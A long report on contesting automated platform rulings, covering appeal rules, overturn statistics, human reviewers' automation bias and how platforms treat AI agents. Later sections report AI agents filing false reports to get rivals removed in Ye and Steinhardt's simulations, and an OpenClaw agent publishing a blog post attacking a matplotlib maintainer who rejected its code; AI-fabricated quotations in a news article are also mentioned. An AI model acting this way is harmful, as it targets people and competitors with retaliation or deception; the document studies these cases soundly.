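
Laws differ in how much of an appeal's design they leave to the company. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They distinguish contestation rules, which spell out the steps, from contestation standards, which state a general aim and leave the details open. They also ask whether a law only provides a procedure or also sets out the person's substantive rights.

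Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a pure standard because it leaves most of the procedure open. The counter-notice procedure in American copyright law is closer to a rule. When a website removes material after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice in a set form. The website must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court.

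A firm or its agent can follow a fixed procedure without a lawyer and can easily tell when a platform has broken it. A fixed procedure also makes it harder for a company to offer an appeal that does nothing. Meta's old form did almost nothing. But a two-week wait is long for a seller who lives on each week's orders, and people who file dishonest complaints can learn the steps too. A standard can adapt to both problems, though often only after years of litigation over what it requires.

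Critics doubt that a right to contest a machine's decision should lead to review by a human. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that a right of appeal to a person is more ambiguous than it seems, and that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. One alternative in the legal literature is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Regulators could then test the whole system, so individuals would not have to notice and contest errors on their own.

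Good calibration wouldn't have helped the lamp firm, though, because the mistake was in its file. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest decisions as well as regulation of whole systems, and the two approaches catch different errors. For a marketplace, fixed rules seem best for deadlines, interim suspension and the right to submit evidence, because a firm needs to know exactly what it can demand. Deciding whether a listing misleads buyers requires a more flexible standard and a reviewer with enough time to apply it.

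## Does human review correct the classifier's errors?

Platforms and AI developers publish how many of their decisions users appeal and how many of those they reverse. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appealed decisions in the DSA's first two years, 30% of which were reversed. Those nearly 50 million reversals are a lot of corrections, but they give little indication of how many errors remain.

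### What the companies report

The table uses Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers bans of Claude users in the first half of 2026. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Ruling | Number | Automated | Appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Share of all rulings reversed |
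|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, posts removed | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Facebook, Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Facebook, accounts closed | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, accounts banned | 11.4 million | Not broken down | 3.5% | 11% | 0.4% |

The shares are approximate, because some appeals concern rulings from an earlier period.

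Facebook Marketplace is the closest match to the lamp firm's situation. Meta removed 82,142 listings there for fraud and deception, received 614 complaints about them and restored 79. It also removed 592,544 ordinary posts for fraud and deception, received 140,904 complaints and restored 76,076. Almost a quarter of the post removals led to a complaint, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the listing removals. The counts would fit if most of the sellers were fraudsters who opened another account, but also if honest sellers thought a complaint was pointless.

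Anthropic's bans are also closer to this report's subject because language models do much of the detecting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes detection and enforcement systems that run on classifiers, which are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. Not every ban is a ruling on conduct, though, since Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason.

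Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. By Anthropic's figures, it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and the number then rose almost eightfold. The share of bans that users appealed has barely changed since 2024, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to 11%. The classifiers may have made more mistakes, or the people handling appeals may have become more generous.

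Overturn rates also differ widely between companies. The blogger Kieran Maynard calculated them in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* from the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN in 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which probably discourages some people with valid complaints.

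Even the share of rulings that software made is uncertain. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the platforms' reports with the EU's database of individual statements of reasons. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

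### When an outside body decides

By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, which has people judge whether a platform followed its own policies, had decided more than 10,200 disputes. It saw the content in 2,907 of them and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the remaining 72% of all its decisions, the platform sent nothing and the user won by default.

Reversal rates look much worse for platforms when they include defaults. Maynard finds that 85.5% of disputes decided by outside bodies went against the platform, and asks whether this is because stronger cases reach that stage or because platforms review their own decisions too generously. Missing files probably explain much of the high rate. The centre's rate would be 88% if its defaults counted as reversals.

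The centre reviewed too few account bans to say much about them. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but got the content for fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, a lower rate than for removed posts (52%) or for posts that platforms had left up after a report (63%). Platforms may find it easiest to hand over the content when their case is strong. Decisions took 65 days on average.

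### Reading an overturn rate

In the marketplace example, the classifier makes 2,930 flags a day, of which 1,980 are false. Suppose sellers appeal 5% of the flags, or about 147, and reviewers reverse 60% of those, or about 88. Even if every reversal is right, the appeals correct about 4% of the false flags, and about 1,890 honest sellers stay flagged.

Now suppose a far better classifier also makes 2,930 flags, of which only 100 are false, and most of the wronged sellers appeal:

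| | False flags | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | False flags corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the example | 1,980 | 147 | 88 | 60% | 4% |
| Better classifier | 100 | 147 | 88 | 60% | 88% |

Both marketplaces would publish the same number of flags, appeals and reversals, so the reversal rate can't be used to distinguish their classifiers. That rate covers only contested rulings, and people contest a ruling when they know about it, think it is wrong and have something to gain. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate.

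Facebook's removals for cybersecurity violations show how uncertain the error rate can be. Meta removed almost 1.6 million posts on this ground, received 41,393 complaints and restored 38,730 posts, an overturn rate of 94%. If everyone whose post was wrongly removed complained, about 2.5% of the removals were wrong. If the removals that drew no complaint were wrong as often as those that did, nearly all the removals were wrong. The true rate is probably much closer to 2.5%, but the only reason to think so is that it's hard to believe Meta would run a classifier that is wrong nine times in ten.

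A low overturn rate doesn't show that the rulings are sound either. When reviewers reject an appeal like the lamp firm's because they have only the shipping file, the overturn rate falls and the classifier looks more accurate.

Meta publishes a related figure, the "automation overturn rate", which is the share of automated actions it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 23.1% in Italian. The Italian classifier may be worse than the Slovenian one, or Italian users may complain more often. Meta calls the measure only roughly indicative, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

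### What reversals can prove

Reversals do give a minimum for the number of wrong rulings. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, starts from the observation that when a platform reverses a ruling on the original evidence, it concedes that the ruling was wrong. There must therefore be at least as many wrong rulings as such reversals. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, though the minimum is less informative if few people appeal.

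In their example, a platform makes one million removals and has promised to get no more than 3% of them wrong. If it reverses 47,000 after appeals, at least 4.7% were wrong and it has missed its target. Some of the reversals might be goodwill gestures or mistakes, but the platform would still have missed its target unless these made up more than 36% of the reversals, because the 30,000 errors it allowed itself are about 64% of 47,000. The platform can conclude this before the deadline for appeals, because the number of reversals can only rise.

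The argument holds only if the reversals concern the same rulings as the total and the reviewers applied the same rule to the same evidence. A reversal based on new evidence doesn't count, so the lamp firm's collection receipts would keep its case out of the calculation. This minimum therefore mostly counts errors caused by misread rules and leaves out those caused by false records.

TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show how such a check might work. TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Trujillo and colleagues count 258.7 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative. If 2.4% of them were wrong, there were 6.2 million errors. But reversals in 46.2% of the 15.4 million complaints in Maynard's table come to 7.1 million, more than the estimated number of errors.

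This doesn't prove that TikTok's accuracy figure is wrong. Some of the reversals may concern earlier decisions, or complaints from people who wanted a post taken down, and Maynard also counts partial reversals. Agarwal and colleagues would treat the mismatch as a reason to check whether the two sets of records describe the same decisions. Outsiders can't check this, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to declare in advance an accuracy target they could be held to.

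### Auditing the rulings nobody appealed

Finding the errors that nobody contests requires a random sample of the uncontested rulings, of which the marketplace in the example has about 2,783 a day. If people decided a random 200 of these again from scratch, they would find about 136 errors with the original classifier, for an estimated error rate of 68%, give or take 6 or 7 percentage points. With the better classifier, they would probably find one error or none. At ten minutes per ruling, the review would take four people roughly a day, and the marketplace could repeat it every month.

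In dispatch cases, the auditors should check the courier's own log as well as the file given to the classifier. They shouldn't see the classifier's label, and the sample should include some permitted conduct so that they can't assume every file was flagged.

Meta's audits of its removals sometimes use two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers can still share a mistake, and Agarwal and colleagues consider a platform's audit less independent than it looks because the auditors use the same rulebook and tools as the classifier. The risk of shared mistakes may grow as language models take over measurement as well as enforcement. Meta has begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content is on its platforms, while also deploying more advanced models to enforce its rules.

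An audit of flags also misses the violations that a classifier does not flag. In the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook's automated systems had a precision of 96% but a recall of 52%, so they caught about half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. That gap more likely comes from how YouTube defined or calculated recall than from a real difference in performance. Either way, a buyer cannot use the figure to learn how many deceptive sellers get through.

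Random review doesn't guarantee better decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals picked 5% to 10% of its draft opinions at random for a quality check before issuing them. Because the selection was random, researchers could compare the checked opinions with the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recount that the check had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. The reviewers apparently missed or didn't fix the errors that mattered to the higher court.

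### What people do with a machine's answer

An appeal reviewer normally sees the classifier's ruling before deciding, and experiments show that this can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

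Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who were trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training evidently didn't protect them from its errors.

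People also often make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors in the GPT-4 group seem to have had the better answer available and not used it.

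In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This pattern matches the reasoning behind learning to defer, and it counts against asking a reviewer to approve every ruling.

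Explanations help less than the laws on reasons seem to assume. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model gave an explanation, people relied on its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers if the model also supplied sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself. For the marketplace's reviewers, a link to the courier's log would probably help more than another paragraph of argument.

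The same problem appears in fact-checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people judge claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. People with explanations were faster than people with search results and about as accurate, but they relied on the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing a case for the claim next to a case against it reduced this overreliance, though it didn't make people significantly more accurate than search results did. A tool for reviewing a classifier's labels could similarly draft the best argument for keeping a label and the best argument for removing it.

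The order and pace of review also matter. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they liked the most effective designs least. If the marketplace judged its reviewing software by staff satisfaction or cases closed per hour, it would tend to remove the features that made people think.

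Most of these participants did not have a long queue of cases or a manager counting how many they closed, and diagnosing an illness differs from applying a rule against misleading listings. The effects might be weaker for reviewers who see the classifier fail every day. They are likely to be stronger when the classifier is accurate, since a reviewer who has agreed with it 200 times in a row has little reason to examine the next case closely.

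### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013–2015

Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud before anyone established how often it was wrong. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not a language model. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had earned all the money before losing their job appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

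When the records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If no answer came in time, the system could rule that the person had lied on purpose. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the total from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued, and later re-examined the cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article by Robert Charette in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong.

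The second group did much better, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a phone call to a click. Even if staff involvement caused the whole difference, the state wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people whose cases had some. An employee who saw the same averaged earnings and unanswered questionnaire that the software used had no additional reason to doubt the result.

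An appeals process existed throughout, but it didn't reveal the scale of the problem, partly because many people learned of the accusation only when the state began taking their money, often after the deadline to appeal had passed. The scale became clear when all the cases were reviewed. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Green's objection to human oversight

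In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human involvement, for example by restricting solely automated decisions or by requiring the human input to be meaningful. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, because they are poor at telling good machine advice from bad.

His second claim is that the policies still do harm. Requiring human oversight makes it acceptable to deploy a system that nobody would accept on its own, and when the system fails, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of on the officials who bought it or the company that built it. For a firm in Uber's position after its 2026 fine, the cheapest response could be to hire people to click "confirm". The lamp firm could end up worse off, because buyers' agents might be more willing to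 boycott it if its label read "checked by our staff".

Green wants a public body to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and to present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the case and approve or reject it. He doesn't propose removing people from these decisions. A marketplace would do the equivalent by testing its reviewers and publishing the results before it advertises that humans check the labels.

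In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what the person can do. But they note that a human might have jobs other than correcting errors, such as taking responsibility for the decision, treating the affected person with dignity, or slowing the process down. A reviewer who is bad at catching errors might still do one of these, though lawmakers have to specify which job they want done and provide for it. Some oversight requirements can therefore be justified despite Green's argument, but a seller who needs a label removed still needs a reviewer who can correct errors.

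Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on what they know, and the right intentions. A reviewer with ten seconds per file can't take in the relevant facts, and one whose bonus depends on speed may not have the right intentions. Legal definitions of meaningful review mostly cover power and information, since a statute can't easily require a reviewer to stay alert.

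Green's evidence is also mainly about people who supervise a machine's output using the information the machine had. An appeal is different when the appellant provides new evidence. The lamp firm's reviewer only needs to notice that a receipt dated 3 March contradicts a scan dated 7 March. Green's first claim is therefore much weaker for appeals with new evidence, though it loses little strength for appeals decided on the original file.

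### Where review has worked

One of the best examples comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

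The staff in Allegheny had taken the call themselves and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. The radiologists had the scan, the same evidence the AI had supposedly used, and were much easier to mislead. Michigan's staff apparently had little beyond the faulty records. Access to separate information is the most plausible explanation for the difference, and it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about sources, though three cases from different fields can't establish a rule.

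Appeals Centre Europe's work on account bans also shows that reviewers depend on seeing the content in dispute. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre obtained the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it, which TikTok did. In thousands of other cases, equally competent and independent reviewers had no post to read.

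Reviewers should also get only the cases they judge better than the classifier does, and form a first view before they see its label. Any of these measures may fail in a particular marketplace, and laws that require human review rarely require anyone to test it.

The marketplace could test its reviewers at little cost. Each week it could add 50 old files with known mistakes to the ordinary queue, including a few with a misdated depot scan, and count how many the reviewers catch. It should also add 50 correct rulings, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 45 of the mistakes and wrongly reverse 5 of the correct rulings, their decisions are worth having. If they catch 10 and wrongly reverse 10, they are doing no better than chance, and the marketplace would do more good by spending their wages on fixing the courier data.

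## What happens today when the party classified is an AI agent?

The lamp firm's owner can read a statement of reasons, find her collection receipts and ask for a review. The AI agent that wrote her listing usually has none of these options, and any complaint has to come from her as the account holder. Many platforms turn agents away because they are software, without considering what the agents did.

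### Blocked as a bot

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which argues for giving agents wider access, describes how platforms, mainly in the United States, treat agents that act for a user. Until about 2024, websites relied on robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid, and on technical signs of automation, such as a suspicious internet address or requests arriving faster than a human could make them. These signs separate software from people, but they don't separate a program that copies a whole site from an agent that is buying one lamp for one customer. Newer agents can control the user's own logged-in browser, which makes them harder to detect. Platforms have responded with more tests to check that visitors are human, with lawsuits, and with terms of service that restrict automated access, including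 those of Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times.

Platforms often secretly block or slow down agents, according to Pattison and colleagues, so a user can't tell whether her agent is bad at its job or the site is obstructing it. The agent may learn as little as the newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, which received only "No response" when it broke a hidden rule.

Sometimes the penalty falls on the agent's user. The head of product at X threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own agents. Under the Digital Services Act, a banned user in the EU would at least have the right to be given reasons and to complain. But a site that only shows the agent a test it can't pass hasn't restricted anyone's account or content, so it's doubtful that the Act gives the user grounds for a complaint.

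The user's permission may not be enough either. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose agents shop for users, and the preliminary injunction in that case points towards requiring agents to have authorisation from both the user and the platform. In March 2026 a court temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents on Amazon, so the law is unsettled.

Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with one agent more openly. In March 2026 TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing articles and writing new ones. Reviewers flagged it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues, who want platforms to admit more agents, do not object to this ban.

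### Agents that report their rivals

A platform that admits agents has to find out which of them break its rules, and it could ask them to report one another. Hadfield and Weingast's boycott game also relies on complaints from those affected, but it leaves out false complaints made for profit. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put such complaints at the centre of three simulations:

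- In a marketing simulation, 16 to 64 agents write posts for their products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and include a ban on deceptive claims.
- In a chatbot simulation, pairs of agents answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In a fishing simulation, 4 to 20 agents take fish from a shared lake. The stock regrows, but if the agents take too much it collapses and nobody earns anything more.

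Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. The matching good agents had extra training on good advice and secure code. In other runs they used prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system. They gave every agent the rules.

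Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting eight times. Afterwards, the language model gpt-5-mini judged whether each agent had broken a rule at any point. A more expensive judge agreed with it on about 81% to 89% of the agents, and gpt-5-mini's errors were more often missed violations than false ones.

The first enforcement system removed any reported agent immediately, without checking the report. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad advice or insecure code filed a much larger share of false reports than their good counterparts, and the system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports.

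Ye and Steinhardt think the difference is strategic. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, whereas a fishing agent gains most when those that overfish are removed. The agents' written reasoning supports this, since only the bad agents wrote about using reports to eliminate competitors. The pattern also held with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Agents given only a prompt to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports emptied the fishing simulation within three rounds.

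A removed agent could not appeal. It got no further turns and earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The surviving agents saw a list of those banned, but not who had reported them. The first system never decided whether the target had broken a rule, so there was no ruling to contest. Ye and Steinhardt also tested four systems that check reports, none of which lets the target reply or reconsiders a removal. Their suggestions for future work include temporary suspensions and a second, more capable judge for some reports. These changes would make mistakes less harmful or less common, but the target still could not reply.

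### Scoring the reporters

In the simplest of the four improved systems, a very small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. A harsher version also removes any agent whose report fails this check. The other two give each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty),

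where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the check has confirmed. A new agent starts at 2/3. When several agents report the same target, the platform adds up their scores and runs the check only once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a record of false reports is not.

In the plain version, the penalty is the number of reports that failed the check. In the version with rising penalties, the first failed report adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. After two failed reports and none confirmed, an agent's score is 2/5 in the plain version and 1/6 with rising penalties. To get back to 2/3, it would need 4 confirmed reports in the plain version and 18 with rising penalties. An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones and keep its score at 2/3 or above in the plain version, but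 only 9 with rising penalties.

The next table shows how well each system separated rule-breakers from the rest when the bad agents had the harmful extra training. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Enforcement system | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
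| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. The score with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of them, and its lowest value was 1.77. Removing false reporters worked best when the prompt explicitly told bad agents to abuse the reporting system, because they got themselves removed. But this method did worse than chance among the chatbots in the table. It punishes a good agent for one honest mistake as severely as it punishes a bad agent for a campaign of false reports.

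The best system wrongly removed about half as many agents as the first one while catching the same share of rule-breakers. Reliability scores therefore reduce the need for appeals but don't replace them, because the agents still wrongly removed are removed permanently. The scores also don't measure the quality of the evidence. If a rival reported the lamp firm's agent, the check would use the same misdated shipping file that misled the marketplace's classifier, so it would confirm the report and raise the rival's score.

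The simulations were stylised. Few real marketplaces would have a population that is half bad, and nobody in the simulations tried to manipulate the model that checks the reports. The set of agents was also fixed, so a banned agent couldn't come back under a new name with a fresh score of 2/3, as it could on a real platform that didn't know who was behind it.

### Who would be appealing?

An appeal has the same weakness. A limit of one appeal per ruling, a bond or a correction to a label means little unless it attaches to a particular party. The agent has to persist until the reviewer decides, so that the ruling is still about it. At least for now, the principal has to be accountable for the appeal, supply the receipts, pay any fee and take the consequences if the receipts are forged. Whether an agent should be able to appeal by itself is a separate question.

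It isn't obvious what counts as the same agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest identifying an "instance", a model running for one particular user with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model may behave differently, so a ruling on one shouldn't automatically count against the other. An instance can also change. Suppose the marketplace labels agent 4471, the lamp firm's seller agent, and the firm then replaces the model behind it. If the label concerns a promise the firm broke, it should stay, because the firm still owes its customers. If it concerns the old model's tendency to invent product claims, it should probably lapse once the new model passes a test.

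Chan and colleagues propose several tools for attributing actions to agents and those responsible for them:

1. Identity binding verifies a legal identity, such as a person or company, and links it to an agent or its actions.
2. Certification attaches claims to an agent that others can check, for instance about which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it.
3. An agent ID is a unique identifier for an instance, which can carry its certificates and its link to a legal identity.

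Existing logins do part of this job. When an agent uses its owner's account, the platform can trace its actions to that account. But the login doesn't link the agent's behaviour on one service to its behaviour on another, or to the work of any sub-agents it creates. If the lamp firm's agent moved to a second marketplace, neither the label nor a successful appeal would carry over.

An agent can be bound to its owner's identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only when needed, for example for legal action. But thieves could target the stored personal information, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Certificates can also be worthless. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy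 than those without. Chan and colleagues leave open what recourse people should have when a certificate is wrong, and a firm whose agent lost its certificate by mistake would need such recourse.

Hadfield, also a senior author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues that only law can supply the identity that AI agents lack. Someone suing a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the public register gives a name and an address for legal papers. The agents available in mid-2025 didn't need such identification, since users had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase. Agents that act alone for days will need "public, durable, and traceable identification". Private schemes can provide some of this, but they can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, and an agent may also harm outsiders.

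The register she proposes could also show who is entitled to appeal on an agent's behalf, but her proposal includes no procedure for contesting a revocation. Revocation would work as an "off-switch" with every trading partner, so a mistaken revocation would hurt the lamp firm far more than the marketplace's label did.

*Law at the Speed of AI* summarises another registration scheme, proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, which has two levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds its function, the party responsible for deploying it, the data it may access and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. An appeal body would need something like the standard level, because it couldn't work out from an identifier alone whom to ask for evidence. The EU's register of AI systems records a system and its provider, but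 probably leaves out most agents because they fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a dispute arose over a code submission from an AI agent when nobody knew who was behind it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun and running on OpenClaw, submitted a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language that volunteers maintain. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission and told the agent that its own website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was meant for human contributors.

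The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh gave his reasons for the refusal in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project requires a human to take part in any new code contribution, to save its volunteers' time. He had also set this task aside so that a beginner could learn from it, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change.

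The refusal differs from most of the rulings discussed so far, because a person made it and the only consequence was that the project didn't use the code. A post on jmason.ie (2026) questions the idea that an open-source project has to accept every contribution. Still, the agent got a better explanation than most blocked agents do. Shambaugh named the rule and the fact that triggered it, and the agent could answer in the same thread. The fact was true, so an appeal on the facts would have failed, and the agent's only real complaint was about the rule. The maintainers later discussed the change itself and decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so a second look on the merits would not have helped the agent either.

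Shambaugh was the one who lacked a remedy. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his account of what happened. An article about the story on the news site Ars Technica contained invented quotations attributed to him. He could complain to the publisher, which withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, but he had nobody to complain to about the agent. Its account was still active days later, and no one had claimed it.

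The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, he called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it. His account is weak evidence, since he is anonymous and has an obvious interest in denying responsibility, and Shambaugh had thought it entirely possible that a human prompted the attack. According to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces a later post by Shambaugh, the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He also left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

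Registration would have given Shambaugh the name of someone to contact on the first day. It might also have made the operator more careful, though a malicious one could skip registration. The accounts don't show that a formal appeal would have prevented the attack, since the agent could already reply to the decision and published the post anyway.

### Making platforms justify a block

Matplotlib gave a reason for keeping AI agents out of one task. Pattison and colleagues want platforms in general to have such reasons, and they propose three principles.

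The first is delegation, meaning that a user who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient, or to the user's choice of web browser. One objection is that platforms can already stop people from lending an account to a friend. They answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas the agent was never going to be a customer. This answer works well for an agent that reads a newspaper for its subscriber. It is less convincing for one that buys up every discounted lamp in a second, which the user was entitled to do but could not have done herself.

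Under the second principle, transparency, platforms must disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents must identify themselves and their principals. But where a person could browse anonymously, her agent could prove that someone had authorised it without saying who.

The third principle, proportional restriction, requires a platform to base any limit on concrete risks. Evidence can come from incidents, from audits, or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to happen. Legitimate grounds include server costs, fraud, other people's privacy and conduct that would be illegal if the user did it herself. A platform can't justify a restriction by the need to protect itself from competitors or by speculation about what agents might do. The restriction must also pass a three-part test from constitutional law: it has to advance its stated aim, no milder measure can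 achieve that aim, and its drawbacks can't outweigh its benefits.

Suppose the marketplace bans all outside buying agents, citing fraud, but promotes an agent of its own. The ban might pass the first part by reducing fraud, but it would probably fail the second, because the marketplace could instead require each agent to show who authorised it, or hold payments until delivery. Ye and Steinhardt's results could count as test evidence that some agents will abuse a reporting system, but they wouldn't justify barring all agents from reporting, because the reliability score is a milder measure that dealt with much of the abuse.

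Pattison and colleagues accept that some online spaces are for humans, but treat these as exceptions that need a concrete justification. Matplotlib's rule seems to meet that standard, since Shambaugh could explain whom the task was for and how an agent's contribution would burden the volunteers.

Platforms also have legitimate complaints. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. Companies that collect training data are a bigger burden. In 2025, their traffic on websites that use the security company Cloudflare was as much as 32 times that of agents acting for users. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms keep blocking these collectors, but a platform can block them without also blocking users' agents only if it can tell the two apart, which again depends on identification.

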